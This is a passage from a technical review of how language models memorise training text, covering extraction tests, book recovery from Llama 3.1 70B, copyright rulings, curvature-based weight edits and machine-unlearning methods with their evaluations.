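About 24% of the apparent ten-token extractions were therefore false positives, although the comparison can't show which ones. The 5% figure for longer continuations is too high, because the only control the model reproduced turned out to contain text from its training data.

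The last row uses probabilities instead of greedy decoding, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which Cooper and colleagues subtracted. Unseen ten-token continuations often have high probabilities, so the threshold for counting a short continuation as memorised can be as high as 0.95, while for 50-token continuations it can be as low as 0.0000089. The test therefore found more memorisation in the longer continuations, even though the model reproduced them less often.

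The result depends on how well the controls match. A change in the topics of new Wikipedia entries might explain part of the difference for ten-token continuations, but it's unlikely to explain the nearly twentyfold difference for 50-token ones.

The false-positive rate is an average over passages. A training passage that continues the ten times table would pass almost any threshold set using ordinary prose, even though the model can derive it without memorising it. A tester making a claim about that passage would have to compare it with other multiplication tables.

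### How unevenly models memorise books

For a single book, there is no large population of similar passages to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They moved a window through each book and calculated the probability of every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. They then took the highest probability in the newer book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used that as the threshold for the older one.

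They first had to remove quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model could have memorised from other sources. The final thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, so even the most predictable 50 tokens of an unseen book took 70 to 90 bits to encode, or a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per token.

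The table shows what share of each older book's text lies in passages above the threshold, and what share still does when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| Book in the training data | Above the threshold | Above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold. These comparisons have no calculated false-positive rate, and another new book by the same author might contain a more predictable passage, which would raise the threshold. But most of the memorised text also exceeds the much higher threshold, so the overall finding probably wouldn't change.

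Most of this text would almost never appear in an output. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text "extractably memorised" only if it exceeds the threshold and someone could generate it in a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if up to five tokens in each passage may differ. A company that checked only its model's outputs would therefore miss most of what the weights hold about this novel.

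Some books are much easier to recover. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book from a short snippet of its opening. The copy was a 99.2% match, and most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. At almost every step, the correct token had by far the highest probability, so the model could keep going using the text it had already generated as the prompt. The model also generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word from the book's first sentence.

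The same procedure failed with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model wrote new text in a similar style, but it named the novel's hero, James Stark, although the prompt hadn't mentioned him. It had evidently learned some facts about the book, from the novel itself or from reviews, without storing enough of the wording to reproduce it.

Repetition probably explains much of this unevenness. People quote and repost popular novels online, while a less famous thriller may occur in the training data only a few times. Meta hasn't published Llama's training data, so outsiders can't count the copies. The unevenness makes general estimates hard to interpret. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and warns that such figures depend heavily on the model, the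 data and the test.

### Whether generalisation explains extraction

Morris and colleagues trained small networks on large datasets without duplicates and found that the networks completed training passages about as often as passages they hadn't seen. They concluded that generalisation explained all the successful extraction in that setting.

Cooper and colleagues reply that this doesn't make extraction unreliable as evidence, because a matched comparison can separate memorisation from predictability. They also object that Morris and colleagues didn't account for training data containing near-copies of the supposedly unseen passages. A network trained on a near-copy may succeed on the "unseen" passage through memorisation, which would make the two rates look more alike than they should. The concern is reasonable, since Liu and colleagues found that near-copies let models complete many passages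 even after exact copies had been deleted.

However, both sides compare training text with unseen text, and their results are largely compatible. By the earlier estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 0.1 bits of information on an average 50-token training passage. That would raise the passage's probability by only about 7%, far too little for an extraction test to detect. A passage becomes extractable when it takes up much more than an equal share of the model's capacity, usually because it occurs many times in the training data. Morris and colleagues had removed such repetition. Even in OLMo 2, about 97% of the 50-token Wikipedia passages failed the probabilistic test.

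Morris and colleagues are probably right that a model trained on varied text without duplicates will reproduce little that it couldn't have predicted anyway. But their result doesn't carry over to released models that have seen popular books many times, and general skill at English wouldn't let a model write out 304 pages of Harry Potter. Researchers could test how far the result extends with a matched comparison on a large model trained on thoroughly deduplicated text.

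### How often models repeat training text unprompted

Extraction tests measure what a model can reproduce when the tester already has part of the text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied how often models reproduce training text when the user doesn't already have part of it. They tested Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text, a Danish model built from Comma, and OLMo 3 32B. For each kind of prompt, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the full training data for matches. They checked the Danish model against both its English and its Danish data, which made four combinations of model and training data.

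| Prompt | Outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Everyday sentences rarely led to long matches, and when they did, the matching text was often a Bible passage or a reading exercise. The highest figure, 41.4%, is for OLMo 3 without a prompt. Barmina and colleagues examined 100 matches from that group, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. Without a prompt, Comma mostly repeated licences, code and website templates. The Danish model's English data has the lowest figure in the last row because that model mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

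Most of the reproduced text was common in the training data. The first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred there between 4 and 149 times, depending on the model and the prompt. But 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long match that occurred only once. These cases seem to conflict with the evidence that models rarely reproduce a passage after a single exposure, but near-copies and shared templates may explain many of them, because the search counted only exact copies.

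The study also shows that the standard test, which checks only for the expected continuation, misses a lot of text repeated from the training data. When the prompt was the beginning of a training document, the model continued with the next 50 tokens of that document in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

These were base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the rates may not apply to commercial products. Users also rarely submit an empty prompt. A request that names a book might produce more training text than an everyday sentence, but Barmina and colleagues didn't test this.

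In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from four commercial models. In most of their experiments, they recovered no more than 10% of the text.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court used reasoning similar to an extraction test. It compared the song lyrics with the model's outputs and ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. It also held that a text stored only as probability values can still be a copy. An appeal is pending, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In July 2026 the same court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as model parameters, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*.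 That judgment isn't final either, according to CMS. The High Court in London had reached the opposite result in Getty's case against Stability AI because the model did not store the pictures, and Getty took that ruling to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons. Courts in the United States have not yet decided whether weights contain a copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, one of whose two authors has represented AI companies in copyright cases, predicts that they will find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Killer Instinct*. *The Da Vinci Code* would be a harder case, because the model has memorised more than two-thirds of it but a user could recover only a fraction.

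## Where memorised text sits in the weights

An extraction test can show that a model has memorised a passage, but not which weights are responsible. An engineer needs to know this to delete the passage. The engineer can erase memorised text without damaging the model's general skills if the two depend on different weights, but not if they depend on the same ones.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from reasoning in OLMo 2 7B. They deleted parts of three layers, without giving the method a list of passages to remove, and the model stopped reciting almost all the training passages they tested. It could still solve logic puzzles but became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

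### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

The method relies on the curvature of the loss. A direction in a network's weights is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. Training ends near a low point of the loss, and moving the weights a small distance t from there along some direction raises the loss by about ½ht², where h is the curvature in that direction. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if h is 2, and by 1 if h is 200. If h is close to zero, the direction is flat, and the weights can move a long way along it with little effect on the loss.

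Earlier studies measured curvature one training example at a time and found that it was high for memorised examples. A small change to the weights can break exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues instead average the curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses the pattern. Suppose a direction matters to one passage in a million, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for all others. Its average curvature is 0.0001. A direction that helps with grammar in every passage, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1, which is 10,000 times as high.

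This argument assumes that different memorised passages depend on different directions. If they all relied on a common mechanism for reciting, that mechanism would have a higher average curvature and might survive the edit. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers some support for the assumption for rare passages. In Pythia, training on other text had almost no average effect on memorisation of passages that occurred up to five times, which is consistent with their using directions that are rarely used for other text. But it steadily weakened memorisation of passages that occurred more often, so those probably share directions with other text.

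### Ranking and deleting the flattest components

Nobody can calculate every curvature in a large network, because a full table for just a million weights would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately. A weight matrix W turns a list of input numbers, a, into a list of outputs, Wa. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each position they recorded a and a second list, g, which gives the loss's sensitivity to each output. They then averaged the products of these numbers over all positions:

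A = E[a aᵀ]

G = E[g gᵀ]

The eigenvectors of A are the patterns that make up the inputs, and each eigenvalue μ measures how strong its pattern is on average. The eigenvectors of G are patterns of change in the outputs, and each eigenvalue λ measures how much such a change affects the loss. Pairing an input pattern with an output pattern gives one component of the matrix, which adds the output pattern whenever the input pattern is present. The component's curvature is approximately λμ, so it is flat if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if its output pattern hardly affects the loss.

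The edit ranks all the components by curvature, λμ, the product of their input and output eigenvalues. It keeps the highest until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, a matrix with input eigenvalues of 9 and 1 and output eigenvalues of 4 and 1 has four components, with curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first accounts for 72% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three.

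Merullo and colleagues edited two MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer transformer. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each token's representation separately. The ranking requires no examples of memorised text, but the researchers used about 500 memorised passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

### Recitation after the edit

In the unedited model, memorised text used the flat components more than ordinary text did. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the components was 23.1% stronger on memorised text, while the most curved tenth was 26% stronger on ordinary text. Both kinds of text used both groups of components, but to different degrees.

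The edit had a much larger effect on recitation. The table compares the edit with two alternatives. The SVD edit uses singular value decomposition, which ranks a matrix's components by size without using any data. BalancedSubnet is an earlier method that takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off.

| | Unedited | Curvature edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
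| Web passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

The model had to continue a 64-token prompt with the correct 48 tokens for the web passages, and supply the last eight tokens for the quotations. None of the methods had used these passages. BalancedSubnet suppressed web passages like those on its list but was much less effective on quotations, while the other two methods suppressed both.

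The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so these results don't show that curvature is the best way to find memorised text. The evidence for curvature is somewhat stronger in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

The curvature edit raised the loss on ordinary text from 4.25 to 4.51 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this loss, so it rose from about 19.0 to 22.8. The unedited 1-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 23.19 on the same text, so by this measure the edit cancelled most of the larger model's advantage from having seven times as many parameters.

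### From recitation to reasoning

The damage varied greatly between tasks. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
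| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Logic puzzles with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Logic puzzles with seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

After the curvature edit, the model kept 74% of its original score on PopQA and 83% on TriviaQA, but 95% when it was given a source text. Its scores on logic tasks rose or fell by a few points, and the gains may be due to chance.

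In one maths problem, the edited model followed the same steps as before the edit and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Common facts also survived better than rare ones. Accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed, while accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. That fits the averaging argument, because many texts use a common fact and few use a rare one.

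Merullo and colleagues interpret these results as a range from recitation, through arithmetic and facts, to reasoning. The scores have no natural point where memorisation ends. An engineer can choose a threshold other than 60%, but any threshold that removes most recitation is likely to also remove some rare facts. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* warns that its method can be "heavy-handed".

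The position of arithmetic is surprising because sums can be derived. The model may have memorised many of them anyway, much as Basareh and colleagues' networks often used as much space for derivable facts as for unrelated ones. It may also calculate sums with precise mechanisms that it seldom uses on ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because a low average curvature shows only that a component rarely matters in the sample. Researchers could test this by measuring curvature on text with far more arithmetic. If the edit then preserved arithmetic but still stopped recitation, the original damage would have come mainly from the choice of sample.

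BalancedSubnet's scores show that a model can stop reciting the web passages without losing so much of its arithmetic ability. But the method often replaced a memorised continuation with nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated many times. It may have learned to disrupt the output when memorised text comes up, which would leave the text itself in the weights.

### A clearer split in image networks

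The separation is easier to study in image classifiers, because researchers can create data that a network has to memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. After their edit, the network gave the random label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The random labels were independent information that only made the network less accurate. Rare facts in a language model are also independent information, but people want to keep many of them.

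In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, a separate group (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) calculated each layer's curvature exactly, which is possible in small networks. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to a standard image collection. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, no number of retained directions separated the ordinary images from the noise images.

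The results also depended on the sample used to measure curvature. In a network trained with 10% wrong labels, an edit across all layers separated true labels from wrong ones when Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. When they included the mislabelled images, that separation disappeared, although some individual layers still showed it. Nobody can guarantee that a large text sample contains nothing a language model has memorised, but memorised passages probably make up far less than 10% of it, so the problem may be milder for language models.

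These edits also affect memorised examples other than the one targeted. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine directions that mattered most to a single noise image, average accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Removing the nine that mattered most to a single ordinary image had far less effect on other ordinary images, and lowered accuracy on new ones by only about one percentage point. Memorised records evidently share some directions. An engineer who used this method to remove one phone number from a language model might therefore remove other people's numbers too.

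Curvature may not identify which records a model will reproduce. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a related measure in image generators, the curvature of the loss as the image changes instead of the weights. The average curvature over the training images rose as the generators began to copy their training data, but an image's own curvature didn't predict how often they would copy it.

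### Conflicting evidence about location

Other researchers have looked for memorised text in particular layers or attention heads (each attention layer contains several heads, which combine information from earlier tokens in different ways). *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises their conflicting results. One team tied memorisation to a single head in the lower layers, while another reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers.

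*Don't Forget!* traces memorisation in the Pythia models to weights throughout the network, with peaks in the lower layers and the MLPs. Yet setting far less than a thousandth of the weights to zero stopped Pythia-1B from reciting any of the 64 memorised sequences in the sample, with little effect on other text. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling one attention head was enough to stop the recitation. All recitation might pass through that head, in which case disabling it would stop the output but leave most of the stored information in other weights.

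Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) that memorisation is distributed across attention heads. They removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in the largest version of GPT-2, choosing heads that the model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of training sequences it could recite fell from 5,540 to 473, and its perplexity on that kind of text improved slightly. Removing a different set of 558 heads, chosen with another benchmark, reduced the number to 1,133. But sets of these sizes must have at least 87 heads in common, so a small group of critical heads could have been in both. Removing 729 heads at random left only 330 sequences but ruined the model's general predictions.

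### Recitation that uses general language skill

In 2024, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* gave a reason memorised text might be hard to isolate. The experiment continued training a small Pythia model in two versions, one with new passages inserted and a control without them. Even the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages. A model can predict those tokens from general knowledge of language, so its weights don't need to store them.

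For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal representations into the control from the model that had memorised the passages. In one version of the test, they copied the finished output of an MLP or attention layer, and in another they copied only the layer's input and let the control's own weights compute the output. In most layers, the second version was more than half as effective as the first at producing the next memorised token, so weights never trained on the passages could produce much of the effect. In a few low layers it was only about 30% as effective, which suggests that those layers held more information specific to the passages. No single intervention reliably produced even four memorised tokens in a row.

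*Reason to Rote* (2025) found a similar overlap in models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. The connections the models used to solve problems correctly appeared to be a subset of those they used to recall the wrong answers. If so, an engineer might be able to delete the connections used only for recall, but deleting every connection involved in recall would also destroy the models' ability to solve the problems.

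This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' results, because a passage can depend on shared weights for its grammar and on rarely used weights for its unusual words. Deleting either set would stop the model from reciting the passage exactly.

### Why stopping recitation doesn't locate the text

Exact recitation is easy to disrupt. If an edit left a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, it would recite a 48-token passage correctly only about 9% of the time. One wrong token can also divert everything after it, because the model continues from its own mistake. *Don't Forget!* reports that 10–20% of the sequences it sampled from a public list of memorised text failed the recitation test on the researchers' own machines, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Comparing a passage's code length before and after an edit, relative to similar unseen text,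 would better indicate how much information the edit removed.

The location of a successful edit is weak evidence of where the text is stored. Merullo and colleagues' SVD edit changed only layer 21, while their curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25, and both stopped nearly all exact recitation of the web passages. Either the text had parts in both places, or at least one edit disrupted information stored outside the layers it changed.

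Deleting a weight that contributes to a passage can also have no visible effect, because other weights may make up for it. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) switched off a neuron, a single unit of an MLP, that contributed to the first line of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model still completed the line. Their method changes what such neurons add to the model's predictions, with at most five changes per passage. They tried it on 634 passages that an earlier OLMo model could reproduce at least approximately. After the edits, 24.45% of the passages still appeared in at least one of 21 outputs from the original prompt.

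Merullo and colleagues also found traces of the memorised text after their edit. When they shifted the start or end of the prompt and kept the best result, the average run of correct tokens rose from 6.6 to 13.3. They don't claim to have removed the text, and they expect some of it to return with further training.

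## Removing information from trained weights

Unlike the curvature edit, most unlearning methods start with a list of passages to remove, such as a phone number or a novel that someone wants a company to delete. Engineers call the listed data the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. They change the weights to try to make the model behave as if it had never trained on the forget set.

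### The retrained model as the target

The surest way to do this is to train a new model on the retain set alone. That costs too much for a large model, so researchers do it mostly in small experiments, where the retrained model serves as the standard for cheaper methods. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, write the goal as an equation:

p_unlearned(y | q) = p_retrained(y | q)

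For every prompt q and every possible answer y, the unlearned model should give y the same probability as a model retrained without the removed data. Many methods aim for less. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which requires a model equivalent to the retrained one, from approximate unlearning, which allows a limited statistical difference. Heuristic unlearning is meant only to make the model refuse to produce the unwanted material.

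A model retrained without some of its training data often still scores well above zero on questions about that data. In one of Cong and colleagues' experiments, a language model scored 64.4 on questions about a set of news articles in its training data, and a model retrained without those articles scored 31.7. The score reflects how many words of the right answer appear in the model's answer. When asked to continue the articles word for word, the two models scored 57.9 and 20.2. The retrained model may have got some answers from other articles about the same events, and it probably got others from general knowledge and lucky guesses. Unlearning aims to match the retrained model, so an unlearned model that scored zero on these questions would miss that target by a wide margin.

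A model retrained without a piece of independent information has to guess it. The TOFU benchmark uses facts about invented authors, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a TOFU question about which of an author's books most shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gave the right title, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*, while the retrained model made up a book called *The X-Ray of Shadows*. Successful unlearning should produce a similarly fluent but wrong answer. The probability that the retrained model gave to the right answer still varied widely between questions, so no single low value is the correct target for all of them.

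### Training a model to forget

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It adjusts the weights to minimise

L = E[log p(x)]

where E is the average over the texts x in the forget set. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the model can always reduce L further by making the texts even less probable. Without a timely stop, the model collapses. Lu and colleagues show a collapsed model that answered the question about the radiologist's son by repeating the word "keen".

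Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, to hold the loss down there:

L = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

A larger α protects the model's other knowledge more but weakens the unlearning.

Preference-style losses adapt a technique that trains chatbots to favour some answers over others. Some versions teach the model to prefer "I don't know". Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, needs no preferred answer and simply treats the forget set as text to avoid. Let r be a text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is then

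L = (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)]

where β is a constant. This loss can't fall below zero, and the pressure on a text fades as its probability drops. With β = 1, NPO starts out pushing as hard as gradient ascent, but it pushes only about 2% as hard once the text's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, scrambles the network's internal representations instead of working on its output. In a chosen layer, it minimises

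L = E[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

Here h(t) is the representation of token t in a forget-set text, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets the length of the target vector. Training moves the representation of every token in the forget-set text towards this same meaningless vector, while a second term keeps the representations of other text in place.

The table gives Cong and colleagues' scores for these methods on the news articles. A good method should score close to the retrained model in every column.

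| | Continuing removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Retrained model | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 32.5 | 34.8 | 46.0 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 46.5 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 49.9 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model. Gradient difference and NPO came within about three points of the retrained model on questions about the removed articles, but fell about ten points behind it on other questions. EASE, Cong and colleagues' own method, trains two small helper models to estimate how much the forget set raised each answer's score, and subtracts that estimate while the main model is running. The main model's weights don't change. That may suit a company that keeps its model private, but anyone with a copy of the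 weights could leave out the correction.

Cong and colleagues also explain why the older objectives don't reproduce the retrained model's behaviour. Each replaces that model's answer with something easier to specify, such as a low probability or a refusal. Suppose a retrained model would still give a certain group of answers a probability of 30%, because other documents support them. A method that holds the group at 5% is off by at least 25 percentage points. But if the engineer suppresses only the exact wording in the forget set, the model can still paraphrase the same information.

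### Wrong answers from models that still hold the right ones

The scores in the table come from the models' answers, and a model can stop giving an answer that its weights still hold. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this behavioural suppression and distinguishes it from true forgetting, which leaves nothing attributable to the removed data in either the outputs or the internal representations.

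Changing the form of a question can expose suppression. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) applied unlearning to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then reordered the answer options. When the unlearned models got a forget-set question wrong in the original order, they answered it correctly in every rotated or reversed order 25% of the time. Retrained models did so only 6% of the time, so luck explains little of the difference.

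Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, object that standard benchmarks count a refusal as forgetting. They trained invented personal details, such as dates of birth, into language models and ran the models as agents, which use tools and write out their reasoning. An agent's reasoning or summary can reveal a detail that its final answer leaves out. None of the twenty published weight-editing methods they tested demonstrably removed the details. Most left the details easy to elicit, broke the agent or failed to match a retrained model. One method, which trains the model to refuse, resisted every extraction attempt in the study, but Yu and colleagues could not verify that the details were gone. Only one intervention achieved selective forgetting, and it corrupts the user's input without changing the weights.

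Scoring only one answer per question can also be misleading. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used the same news articles as Cong and colleagues. NPO cut the score for continuing articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but a leakage score based on 64 random samples fell only from 96.4 to 90.9. This comparison is weaker than the one with LLaVA, because a retrained model would also be more likely to guess right in 64 attempts than in one, and the published table has no score for a retrained model.

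### What the internal states reveal

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a network's outputs can't show whether information has been removed. At its last step, a transformer multiplies its final internal state, a list of numbers R, by a matrix W. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which the network converts into a probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. If a direction in R changes all the scores by the same amount, a network can carry information along that direction without affecting its output.

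Let S be the secret, Z the output token and C the text so far. Under some simplifying assumptions about noise, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log₂(1 + N/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × (variance of the signal)

Here N measures the strength of the secret's signal along the direction, τ² is the variance of the noise there, and ε measures how unequally the direction changes the scores. If the signal follows a bell curve with 15 times the variance of the noise, the internal state holds at least 2 bits about the secret. Unlearning can reduce ε to zero by changing only W. The output then reveals nothing about the secret, but the internal state still holds those 2 bits.

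The theorem shows only that information could remain hidden in a network this way. To test whether this happens in real networks, the researchers trained a separate decoder, or probe, on the internal states of each layer. They used 80% of the forget-set questions for training and the other 20% for testing. Several methods had reduced word-for-word continuation to almost nothing, yet probes still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model gave 2004, but a probe three layers below the output gave the correct year, 2005.

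A probe could get a single year right by a lucky guess, and it may also learn to answer from general knowledge. The best control would be to run the same probe on a model retrained without the removed data, but the main results compare the unlearned models only with the original.

Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained a model to defeat such probes while the probes kept adapting. They tested it with further training on a small part of the removed text. This raised its word-for-word score from 0.9 to 26.8, NPO's from 0.3 to 41.5, and that of a method designed to resist relearning from 0.0 to 41.3. (In the paper's introduction, the new method's score is given as 61% lower than that last one's, but the figures in the table imply 35%.) Cong and colleagues' retrained model scored 20.2 on this benchmark without any such training. That score is the proper target, so the lower scores before the extra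 training were a sign of suppression below it. But the extra training used some of the removed text, so it may have taught the models part of what they then reproduced.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a relearning test that avoids this problem. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

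I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If the organisation had begun in 1949 and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation.

Lowering the probability of the right answer doesn't meet this definition. If a model assigns reasonable probability to 1947 and 1949 but almost none to 1948, anyone who knows how the method works can tell that the answer is 1948. This effect appears in the news experiment, where Cong and colleagues report a score based on a membership test, with zero set by a retrained model. The original model scored −98.7 and the NPO model 108.9. NPO overshot zero by about as much as the original model fell short of it, leaving the removed articles conspicuously improbable.

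Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large network, so Deeb and Roger look for evidence that it is above zero. They apply an unlearning method to a set of facts that nobody could guess from one another or from the rest of the training data. They then divide the facts at random into five groups, briefly train the unlearned model on four of them, and test it on the fifth. If the method only taught the model to avoid giving the answers, the extra training can undo this for the fifth group as well. The four groups contain no information about the fifth, so any answers that come back must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

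One test used a model that had never seen any of the randomly generated birthdays to check whether learning some of them helps a model guess the others. After the same training on four-fifths of the birthdays, the model's best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, and picking the best of several runs probably explains much of the difference.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and facts it had learned in pretraining, namely the dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful in attacks. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. All three methods lowered accuracy on the facts, with training on wrong answers lowering it least.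 After the extra training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same training.

The recovery rate overstates the share of knowledge that survived, because it also counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 75% and the unlearned one 66%, the recovery rate would be 66/75, or 88%. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing provides from both scores would leave 41 points out of 50, or 82%, so most of the information would still have been in the weights.

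Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, accuracy on the dates was still high after the extra training. They also built a model that certainly held hidden facts, by training birthdays into the lower half of a network's layers and then suppressing them by changing only the upper half. The suppression reduced accuracy on the birthdays from 98% to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back to 83%.

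The methods did much better on birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, and a rate that low may be little more than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented facts and then remove them, make unlearning look easier than it is for facts from pretraining. However, the evidence comes from a single dataset.

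### Objections to relearning tests

Feng and colleagues argue that relearning tests can teach a model the answers they are supposed to reveal. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly, though it had never seen their answers. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped the model guess.

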